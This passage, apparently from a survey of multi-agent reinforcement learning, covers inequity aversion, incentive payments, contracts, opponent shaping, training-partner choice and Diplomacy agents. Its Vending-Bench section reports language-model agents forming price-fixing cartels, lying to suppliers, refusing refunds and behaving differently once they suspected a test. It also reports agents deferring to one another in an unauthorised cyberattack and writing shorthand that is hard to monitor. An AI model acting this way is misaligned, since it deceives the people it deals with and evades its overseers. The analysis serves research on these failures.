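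The envy term can therefore cause friendly fire. Suppose two agents have α at 5 and β at 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. One agent has picked nothing and the other has picked one apple, so the first agent's adjusted reward is −5. If it fires, its own score falls to −1 and its teammate's to −49. The team loses 51 points, but the first agent's adjusted reward rises to −3.4 because it is no longer behind. The guilt term does not have this effect, but it restrains an agent only while that agent is ahead.

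Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, saw a similar failure in Commons Harvest with seven agents. Inequity-averse agents that could see each other's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total averaged −1,935.

Separately owned agents are also unlikely to know each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then apply that model to what its teammates saw and did to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The agent also estimates what a teammate can expect to earn later, so that an agent cleaning the river does not look worse off than it is.

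In Clean Up with five agents, this version of inequity aversion produced more apples than the version with true rewards, and its poorest agent earned more than twice as much. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Agents that simply valued their teammates' true rewards produced 1,530 apples, about 14% more, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning. The poorest earned nothing, so its owner would have little reason to leave it in the team.

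The method still requires access to what every teammate observes and does during training, which owners may not want to provide. Inequity aversion also collapsed when agents could see only the part of the map around them, because the estimates of future earnings showed gaps between agents that did not exist.

### Exploitation by a selfish teammate

A selfish agent can exploit one that cares about its teammates. In the earlier two-aircraft example, a considerate aircraft that always waits destroys no enemies when its partner shoots through it, while the partner destroys five. If the partner is still learning, training reinforces this behavior. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents with the guilt term were quite exploitable, since the group cooperated only when every agent had it.

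Giving each aircraft more concern for its partner's reward makes this worse. Suppose an aircraft adds a fraction r of its partner's reward to its own. If the partner waits, the aircraft does best to wait when r is above two thirds. If the partner shoots, it does best to wait when r is above one quarter. An aircraft with enough concern to cooperate with a partner that waits will therefore also wait while a selfish partner shoots.

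Exploitation is a stronger objection to built-in concern when a team has several owners than when it has one. If the considerate aircraft shot back, the team would destroy two enemies instead of five, so someone who cares only about the team's total in that encounter would prefer that it not shoot back. The aircraft's owner would disagree, because the aircraft earns nothing, and the owner could withdraw it or retrain it to be selfish.

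Even considerate agents may defect if they expect their partners to. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which players value each other's payoffs but do not know how much the other player values theirs. When the loss from being exploited is larger than the gain from exploiting, the same players with the same accurate beliefs about how altruistic others are can all cooperate or all defect. Cooperation can also break down if players doubt those beliefs. An owner who makes an agent care about others therefore also needs some assurance about the partners it will meet, or a way to make the agent's help conditional on theirs.

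### Paying teammates to help

Agents that keep their own rewards can reward teammates for helping them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called LIO ("learning to incentivize others"), which gives each agent a second neural network that decides how much to reward each teammate for its actions. The teammates learn from their own rewards plus these added ones. The giver then checks how their behaviour has changed and adjusts what it offers to increase its own reward minus what it gives away.

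In the Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never found a solution, because pulling the lever benefits only the other agent. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9 points, with one rewarding the other for pulling the lever. In Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

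Payments can also help an agent exploit its partner. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The LIO agent learned to pay its partner to cooperate while it defected itself, and together they lost about 3 points instead of the 2 they would have lost if both had cooperated.

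A payment just above 1 point makes this worthwhile for the partner, but leaves the partner hardly better off than if both had defected. The recipient cannot refuse a payment, and the method does not prevent an agent from paying one teammate to disable another. The researchers leave open how to stop agents from misusing payments.

*History Matters* (2026) tested payments in a simpler game, where two agents took turns deciding whether to give up a little reward to give the other a large benefit. Neither agent ever helped without payments, but both always helped when a contract let them transfer money.

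### Contracts that make harm unprofitable

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied binding contracts, in which agents agree before the game on payments that depend on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still choose any action, but the program then transfers reward between them as agreed.

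For the two aircraft, the contract could require an aircraft that shoots through its partner to transfer 2.5 points to the partner. If both shoot, the transfers cancel out.

| Points after payment | B waits | B shoots through A |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 3, B 3 | A 2.5, B 2.5 |
| **A shoots through B** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 1, B 1 |

Without the contract, A earns 5 points by shooting at a waiting partner and 3 by waiting. With it, shooting earns only 2.5. Waiting is then the better choice for each aircraft, whatever the other does. Both benefit from signing, because without a contract both would shoot and earn 1 point each.

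The payment has to be more than 2 points, or an aircraft would still gain by shooting at a waiting partner. It should also be less than the 3 points a waiting aircraft loses when its partner shoots through it, because a larger payment could let an aircraft profit by flying into its partner's line of fire. If the operator can trace only half of the shots, both limits double.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that rational agents will agree on a contract that produces the highest possible total reward if they can observe the whole game and write sufficiently detailed contracts. The researchers then trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups with contracts reached the best joint result at every size, while agents that learned separately did not. Voluntary gifts did not solve the problem, because an agent is free not to give them.

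In larger games, such as Clean Up with four or eight agents, standard training with contracts did less well. The agents had to learn how to behave under a contract while also learning which contracts to propose. The researchers therefore first trained them under randomly chosen contracts, then let them propose and accept their own. In the more complex games, this approach matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward in almost every case.

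Contracts can also settle conflicts in which one agent has to accept a loss for another. In one of the games, an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1. The ambulance can offer to transfer points to the cars for letting it go first. Agents trained with such contracts did much better than agents that learned separately.

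The main weakness is that the agent proposing the contract can keep nearly all of the benefit. Aircraft A could demand almost 2 points from B as a condition of signing. B would still accept, because it would end up with slightly more than the 1 point it earns without a contract. A would get almost 5. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee of the best total no longer holds. In these experiments, the researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand for each game.

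In a simulation, no agent can break a contract because the program changes the rewards automatically. With real robots, somebody has to detect the harm, work out which robot caused it and collect the payment from its owner. If nobody can do this reliably, the contract fails for the same reason a penalty fails when the program cannot trace who caused the harm. Language-model agents can write the terms themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a contract and the group votes on which to adopt.

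### Learning how a partner will adapt

An agent can also change its partner's behaviour without paying it. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its surroundings, even though the partner is learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed a method known as LOLA that takes the partner's next learning step into account:

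ordinary learner: maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here V₁ is the first agent's expected reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to θ₂ to increase its own reward. That change depends on the first agent's behavior. If the first agent cooperates only with a partner that cooperates, the partner earns more by cooperating and learns to do so.

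The researchers tested LOLA in a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues later used. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 points per round, close to the 1 point lost under full cooperation, while ordinary learners lost 1.98.

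In a second test, the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up. If one picks up a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

LOLA also offers some protection against exploitation, because a LOLA agent soon defects against a partner that defects. But it can exploit ordinary learners. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent lost 1.28 points per round and its ordinary partner lost 1.54. The partner still did better than it would have with another ordinary learner, where each lost 1.99.

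LOLA's main weakness is that, in its basic form, an agent needs access to the parameters of its partner's neural network, which a separate owner is unlikely to reveal. When LOLA agents had to estimate these from the partner's behaviour, the proportion of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt itself.

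Tit-for-tat has another drawback in teams whose members can hurt each other by accident. If one aircraft hits its partner by mistake and both then play tit-for-tat, they take turns shooting through each other. The team destroys five enemies per mission instead of six until another accident or a decision not to retaliate breaks the pattern.

A later method, Advantage Alignment, builds retaliation into the learning rule and works with more than two agents. According to the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), an agent learns to favour actions that benefit its partners when its recent results have been better than expected, and actions that harm them when its results have been worse. An agent could therefore learn to punish its teammates for a loss that none of them caused.

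Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, removed the need for access to the partner's policy. They trained a neural network to decide how an agent should change its own policy after each match, using only the agent's payoffs and what it observed during play. They trained the network with copies of itself, ordinary learners, and partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected, then added opponents trained to exploit it. In a tournament of two-player games, their agent had the highest average score, ahead of methods with access to their opponents' policies.

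However, when Lee and colleagues trained the network with a copy of itself, they credited both agents with the average of their two rewards. The finished agents keep their own rewards, but they use a learning rule that reward sharing helped to produce. Separate owners could adopt such a rule without sharing earnings, provided they trusted whoever trained it.

### Cooperation from working out who the partner is

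In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without a special learning rule or shared reward. The agents used sequence models, neural networks that base each choice on the whole game so far. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves alone.

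Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect when the researchers either removed the simple programs or told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps to find out why. Agents that practised only with the simple programs learned to identify a partner's habits within a game and choose the best response. This made them exploitable, and a new agent trained against one of them learned to extort it by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit. When two of these extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate, and eventually both did.

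The method is promising for separately owned agents because each one learns only from its own reward and needs no information about its partner's network. But the experiments cover only two-player prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting takes a single move and both agents can see it immediately. The same training also produces agents that can extort, so a teammate that adapts to its partners but has never learned to resist extortion could do most of the work for little of the reward.

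## Choosing the partners and opponents an agent trains with

Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to cooperate or defect depending on which partners they practised with, although the payoffs never changed. Rewards set the value of each outcome, but an agent also has to predict what its partner will do, and it learns that from the partners it trains with. Designers therefore have to choose which agents train together, as well as set the team's rewards and penalties.

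### Copies of one policy

Training an agent with copies of itself as partners takes the least work, because the designer has only one policy to train. OpenAI Five learned through this method, called self-play. In about 80% of its games both sides used the latest version, and in the rest the opponents were older versions, which kept the agents from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. Each hero's four teammates were always copies of its current policy.

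Copies of an agent can rely on each other completely because each can expect the other to act as it would, but much of that trust rests on habits that an outsider may not share. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on and can pass safely only if both turn left or both turn right. The team destroys six enemies if they pass and two if they collide. A pair trained together settles on one side and destroys six every time. Another pair, trained from a different random start, is as likely to settle on the other side as on the same one. When an aircraft from one pair flies with an aircraft from the other, the average falls to four, even though both have the same team reward.

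An agent could avoid this by waiting to see which way its partner turns. Waiting loses it one enemy, so it would get five with any partner that has a fixed habit. If q is the chance that the partner has the opposite habit, an agent that never waits averages 6 − 4q enemies, so waiting is better when q is above a quarter. Among copies q is zero, so agents trained by self-play learn not to wait.

Self-play can also leave out partners that do harm. If a team reward stops the copies, early in training, from shooting each other, they train from then on only with partners that hold fire and never practise responding to one that shoots teammates. Training scores don't show this weakness. The team's performance drops suddenly when one member comes from a different training run, or when the designer updates one member but not the others.

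### A varied population

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents are the best-known early alternative. Max Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained 30 agents at the same time on a video game in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. They drew each agent's partners and opponents from the whole population, favouring agents of similar skill, and weaker agents periodically copied the settings of stronger ones. The agents beat strong human players in a tournament. Participants rated them as more collaborative than the human players, although the agents had trained only with one another.

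An agent in such a population learns to rely on its partner to do what most of the population does, and to adjust to the rest. If half the population turns left and half turns right, q is one half and waiting is worth the delay. But agents that all train together can drift towards a common habit. Once all 30 turn right, q is back to zero, and training with the population prepares an agent for a stranger no better than training in a single pair would.

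Separate training runs prevent that drift. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained several pairs of agents separately on a cooking game and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with all of these copies, so that it played with unskilled partners as well as partners with incompatible habits. The new agent worked better with people than agents trained by self-play or by imitating human players did.

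Population training can fail in two ways. An agent may do well with every partner in the training pool but badly with anyone outside it, which a designer can detect only by testing it with partners kept out of training. Or the agent may adopt a cautious style that works moderately well with everyone. In the aircraft example, an agent paired with a copy of itself would keep waiting and score five, when it could have scored six.

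### Partners the agent has never met

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can work with partners it has never seen, without any prior agreement. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, give the example of power plants or buildings whose control systems come from different organisations and have to coordinate. They warn that agents trained as a fixed group tend to be brittle because they depend on their training partners. Some methods have the agent infer its partner's type from the partner's actions, while others keep agents from developing arbitrary signals.

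Training of the first kind teaches an agent to watch and then commit, which helps more the longer the partnership lasts. Suppose the two aircraft meet head-on ten times in a mission. An agent that waits once, learns its partner's habit and then matches it destroys 59 enemies, while one that never waits destroys 60 − 40q on average. Watching is therefore worthwhile when q is above 2.5%, whereas in a single meeting q must be above 25%. In a short encounter with a stranger, a published rule, such as "always turn right", takes less effort than learning.

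Two agents that both wait for the other to move first can stall or collide, so a pair of adaptable agents may do worse than one adaptable agent with a stubborn partner. An adaptable agent can also mistake its partner's unfamiliar way of working for an error or an attack.

### A hostile member of the team

Most researchers who study unfamiliar partners assume that the partners are trying to help. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe outside the laboratory, where somebody might secretly control one of the agents. Their position paper has no experiments, and in 2022 they could name only one earlier study of ad hoc teamwork with adversaries. They hope that training with adversaries will make teamwork more robust, because it has done so for single agents.

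For a team, the method is to include episodes in which one member works against the others, who keep learning from the team's result. The designer has to choose how often such members appear and how much they differ from each other. Fujimoto and colleagues list both as open questions, along with how the reward should account for hostile members.

The first choice has a large effect. Suppose an aircraft can rely on its partner or keep out of the partner's line of fire. With a loyal partner, relying on it brings six kills and keeping clear brings five. With a hostile one, relying on it brings none and keeping clear brings four. In general, if guarding costs c with a loyal partner and saves L with a hostile one, it is worthwhile when the chance of hostility is above

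c/(c + L)

In this example, guarding against every partner helps the team only if more than one in five partners is hostile. If half of the training partners are hostile, an agent that cannot tell which ones they are will learn to guard against everyone. If only one in a hundred partners is hostile after training, the team loses an average of 0.99 kills per mission by guarding against loyal partners and saves 0.04 by guarding against hostile ones.

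An agent does better if it can judge its partner from experience, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it may then have to distinguish a hostile partner from an unskilled one. Suppose a hostile partner hits the agent in 90% of missions, and a loyal but clumsy one hits it in 10%. The table shows the probability that the partner is hostile, depending on how common hostile partners are.

| Hostile partners | Before any mission | After one hit | After hits in two missions |
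|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

With a threshold of one in five, an agent that expects 1% of its partners to be hostile should forgive a partner's first hit and keep away after the second. An agent trained with hostile partners half the time would turn against a clumsy teammate after one accident.

If only one partner in a hundred will be hostile in use, training at that rate gives the agent too few examples to learn from. The designer can include hostile partners more often in training and weight the episodes so that the agent doesn't learn to expect hostility too often. If 20% of training episodes contain a hostile partner and the designer expects 1% in use, each hostile episode should count 0.05 times and each ordinary one 1.24 times.

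A team with too little of this training collapses when one member turns hostile. Agents with too much of it keep their distance from loyal partners, ignore accurate warnings or repeat work that a teammate has already done. Even extensive training helps little against a partner that behaves perfectly until the moment it does harm, since there is no sign of the harm in its past behavior. Limits on what any one member can do, like the Pommerman bomb filter, protect the team better in that case.

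### When training for rivalry spills over

An agent trained to withstand hostile agents may also start to treat others badly. The clearest evidence comes from language-model agents that were competitors, so their conduct was not friendly fire. This evidence still matters for teams because the agents learned the behavior from training that a team designer might also want to use.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending machine and scores it by its bank balance after a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers and orders stock by email. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another. Each keeps its own earnings, and customers almost always buy from the machine with the lowest prices.

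Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a fan site that summarised the test. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else, and got a 40% discount. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods and paid none of them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these two models and a third, Mythos Preview, formed cartels, lied about refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

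Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs then found no case of the earlier deception or power-seeking in the new model.

Price-fixing continued, though less often. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered that another agent might report it for collusion, but agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened price wars against rivals that undercut the agreed price. It sometimes turned down cartels. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for doing so, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to be avoiding punishment, a motive that may not restrain a model when it expects no punishment.

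Removing the training also weakened the model's business skills. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 had talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic describes both weaknesses as downsides of the change and says it is working on training that improves business skills without the misconduct.

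The comparison is strong evidence that the training mattered, because Anthropic knew what it had changed and the most serious behaviour stopped. But Anthropic removed the business training and the adversarial training together, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. The removal also does not explain all of the lost income. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, probably because it then ran out of memory less often.

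Some of the behaviour returned in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and lied to a supplier about a rival offer. In related business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even per email it tried to coordinate prices more than twice as often.

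Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers later models. The amounts below are averages from the test in which each model runs its business alone, while the cartels formed in the arena.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
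| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The most successful model was honest, so a model can do well in this test without lying. Opus 5.5 stopped plotting with rivals but still invented prices in its letters to suppliers, which shows that a developer can remove one bad behavior and leave others.

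Rivals also betrayed each other. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 a bottle and then immediately charged $2.14. Every seller paid $1.50 a bottle, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract customers looking for the lowest price.

The models probably behaved worse in the test than they would in a real business, because the instructions told each one to do whatever it took to make money and many realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were not real. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper that describes the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders,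 never qualified for wholesale prices and came twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it guarded against every supplier and so lost the benefit of dealing with the honest ones.

Andon Labs' experiments do not test whether a model with these habits would also lie to a teammate. The suppliers and customers are the closest comparison to teammates, because a business gains from working with them long-term. Opus 4.7 deceived them too, which is a good reason not to assume that a model will bargain hard only with rivals.

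### Three training regimes and the failures they invite

Developers are starting to train language models in groups, so they again have to choose training partners, this time on a larger scale. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, compares three ways of choosing them.

In fully cooperative training, agents learn to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a job for an agent that directs them. They may also learn to defer too readily to other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that such training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another during an unauthorised cyberattack, so making agents more loyal does not always make them safer. Anderson adds that limits on message length encourage agents to write in shorthand that people may find hard to monitor.

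When agents defer to one another, one agent's mistake becomes the whole team's. Suppose each agent on a team of five has a 1% chance of proposing something harmful during a job. If every agent follows any proposal, the whole team acts on a harmful one in 4.9% of jobs, and a team of 81 does so in 56%. If the agents on the team of five instead check proposals independently and each catches half of the harmful ones, all four teammates accept a given harmful proposal only one time in sixteen. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so their checks would protect the team less than this.

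In credit-based training, several agents work on one task and the program rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson expects agents to leave work to others, exaggerate their own part and hide useful findings so that nobody else can claim them. This is a prediction, but the incentives are real and become stronger when the reward depends on an agent's rank within the group. A difference reward removes some of these incentives, provided it also counts sabotage.

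Competitive training, as in Vending-Bench Arena or any task that only tells agents to make money, encourages conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over others. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after Anthropic dropped this training, so Anderson overstates the change in writing that Claude's misconduct disappeared. Anderson also warns that an agent that learns to resist manipulation by other agents may hold on to its current goal more firmly, which could make it harder for people to correct. Conflict can also arise without hostile opponents in training, as when Claude agents with incompatible tasks fought over a shared piece of software.

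For all three, changing the task so that the bad behaviour no longer raises the reward is more reliable than adding a second model to penalise it during training. Anderson doubts that adding a second model works for long. As long as the behaviour raises the reward, training will also reinforce versions of it that the second model does not detect.

### Choosing a mix

A closed team always has the same members, and one designer controls all of them. Shared habits are an advantage for such a team because nobody else has to understand them. It should train mostly by self-play, perhaps in four games out of five, against opponents that include older versions of the team and agents with other styles of play. In the remaining games, each agent should have a teammate that is out of date, has lost a sensor or sometimes acts at random, since breakdowns and partial updates happen on closed teams too.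 The designer should retrain and retest the whole team whenever one member changes.

Training should include hostile teammates only if an outsider could realistically take over a member of the team. Otherwise, the caution they teach hinders the team and brings little benefit. In a closed team of language models, deferring to teammates is a greater risk, so training should include requests from teammates that an agent ought to refuse or refer to a person, and should reward the agent for doing so.

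A team that will meet strangers needs almost the opposite proportions. It could reasonably start with six games in ten with partners from separate training runs, at every level of skill, and two in ten with copies. Most of the remaining games could be with agents trained only on their own rewards, because a stranger that belongs to another owner is more likely to be selfish than hostile. Openly hostile members might appear in one game in twenty, adjusted to the rate at which the designer expects to meet them. These shares are a judgement and should change if the team does badly with partners that the designer kept out of training.

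What an agent learns from selfish and hostile partners also depends on what the designer rewards in those games. If the designer rewards the agent's own gain or victory over the partner, lying and retaliation can earn as much reward as caution, and the agent may keep lying and retaliating in games with loyal teammates. The designer should reward the team's result and keep the penalties for deceiving or harming a partner, whoever the partner is. The agent then does best with a bad teammate by checking claims, declining bad deals and moving out of the line of fire.

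## Alliances that can be broken: negotiation agents and Diplomacy

A partner that cooperates until it does harm is especially hard to prepare for. In the 1959 board game Diplomacy, almost every ally eventually becomes such a partner. Researchers have worked on artificial players for the game since the 1980s, and some have used it to study how agents make and break agreements.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). Players can build more armies and fleets when they gain centres, and must remove some when they lose them. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. They can promise each other anything, but the rules do not require them to keep their promises.

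Players need allies because all units are equally strong. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of two rival armies that both try to enter Paris and block each other. If a third army supports one of them, that army gets in. The supporting army can belong to another player, so two players together can take places that neither could take alone.

Allies in Diplomacy are rivals, so attacking one is betrayal but not defection within a team. Still, they face the same problem as teammates who each keep their own rewards and know their work together will end, such as robots from two companies near the end of a shared job.

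### Why an alliance has an end date

Only one player can win outright. Two allies can improve their chances by taking centres from the other five players, but eventually the only centres left to take are each other's. If they divide the whole map equally, each holds 17, and either can win by taking one more.

A player who is thinking of breaking an alliance has to compare an immediate gain with the value of further cooperation. Suppose the alliance brings a player c extra centres a year, and a surprise attack on the ally would bring G extra centres at once but end the alliance. With T years left after this one and a discount factor of γ, the attack pays when

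G > c(γ + γ² + … + γᵀ)

Let c be 1, G be 4 and γ be 0.9. If the game had no fixed end, the right-hand side would be 9 and the player would do better to keep the alliance. The table shows how this changes as a fixed end approaches. In the last column, the victim also retaliates, so the attacker loses another centre a year.

| Years left | Cost of losing the alliance | Cost with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
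| 10 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Without retaliation, attacking becomes worthwhile once five years are left. Retaliation delays this until two years are left, but it cannot protect the alliance to the end. In a real game, the attack may also cripple the victim, which weakens retaliation and lets the attacker strike earlier.

The calculation assumes that the ally would otherwise keep cooperating. If the ally can make the same calculation, it will also plan to attack with five years left, so the player does better to attack with six left. The ally can anticipate that too, and the reasoning continues back to the first year. A known end date can therefore prevent an alliance from forming. An uncertain end date is less harmful to alliances. A 10% chance of the game ending each year has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, and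 the alliance remains worth keeping.

The value of a draw also affects whether an agent should betray its ally. Suppose a win scores 1, a two-way draw scores one half for each ally, and a failed betrayal scores 0. Betrayal is then the better choice only if it leads to a win more than half the time. If a draw also scores 0, even a small chance of winning alone is better than a draw.

### Agents that break agreements and agents that punish them

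Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, measured how much agents gain by breaking agreements. They started with agents that had learned Diplomacy without communication, first by imitating human players and then through reinforcement learning. A neural network estimated each player's chance of winning from any position. The researchers then gave the agents two ways to make agreements, both of which covered only the next turn.

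The simpler agreement was a peace pact, in which two agents promised not to attack each other's units or centres. An agent proposed one if simulations of the next turn gave it a better chance of winning with the pact than without it. In the other kind, two agents agreed on the exact moves that both would make. To find terms that both would accept, they looked for the moves that maximised the product of their gains:

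(A's chance with the deal − A's chance without it) × (B's chance with the deal − B's chance without it)

This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. A deal that raises A's chance by 5 percentage points and B's by 1 scores 5, while one that raises both by 3 scores 9, so the agents prefer the more balanced deal.

At first, the program forced agents to keep their agreements. The researchers then introduced deviators, which could accept an agreement and then ignore it. A simple deviator chose its moves as if it had never agreed to anything. A conditional deviator assumed its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the move that best exploited that.

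They also built two kinds of defender. One stopped making agreements with any agent that had broken one. The other, called a sanctioning agent, punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. For each pairing of agent types, the researchers tried every mix, from one against six to six against one.

| Pairing | Result |
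|---|---|
| Negotiators against agents that cannot communicate | Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often with peace pacts and 2.49 times as often with agreed moves |
| Conditional deviators against negotiators that always keep agreements | Deviators won two to three times as often |
| Conditional deviators against agents that stop dealing with them | Deviators had a much smaller advantage or lost it |
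| Conditional deviators against a majority of sanctioning agents | Deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents |

Constant betrayal therefore stopped being an advantage when most of the other agents punished it. Conditional deviators break an agreement for even a slight gain, which provokes punishment early in the game. To test whether an agent could do better by choosing when to break agreements, Kramár and colleagues built a learned deviator. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeded one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. They then searched for the thresholds with which it won most often against six sanctioning agents, using over 40,000 games for each setting.

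The best version of the agent kept 99.8% of its peace pacts and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. With peace pacts, it first broke an agreement at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. That win rate does not measure the benefit of betrayal, because the agent waited until it was already in a strong position.

Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent when the agreements were peace pacts, and 1.0% more often when they were agreed moves. If every game has one winner, the larger figure means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, or roughly one extra win in 400 games. Punishment removed nearly all of the advantage of betrayal but left a small gain near the end of the game, as in the worked example.

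Punishment also lowers the punishing agent's own chance of winning. Suppose one move gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 20%. The sanctioning agent chooses the second move because it then trails the deviator by 3 percentage points instead of 10, even though its own chance falls by 3 points. An agent that learned only from its own wins might stop punishing, and betrayal would then become advantageous again. The researchers acknowledge that their population of sanctioning agents is not completely stable for this reason, and suggest that repeated games with the same players, or a record of each player's reputation, might help.

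These experiments suited punishment unusually well because the agreements were precise and every move was public, so an agent always knew whether its partner had broken one. On a team whose members can hurt each other by accident, punishing a teammate for the rest of the job would do even more damage than tit-for-tat. A shorter punishment, or one that starts only after a second offence, would be safer.

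### Cicero and the promises it broke

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. Between August and October of that year, it played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Cicero is now mainly of historical interest, but its designers tried harder than most to build an agent whose messages reflected the moves it planned to make.

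Meta had records of about 40,000 human games with conversations, many of which contained lies. A language model that imitated these players would have learned to lie too. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict players' moves from their conversations, using only turns on which an automatic detector judged the player was not lying. They used this model to label every message in the records with the moves it implied. Cicero's language model then learned to write messages that matched a given set of moves.

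During a game, a planning program gave Cicero's language model the moves Cicero intended to make that turn. A filter then removed messages that contradicted the plan, catching 65% of them in a small test.

This made a message about the current turn likely to be sincere when Cicero sent it, but left Cicero free to change its mind. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played whichever plan it had calculated last. It chose the move with the highest value of

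expected result + 0.003 × log(probability of the move, given the conversation)

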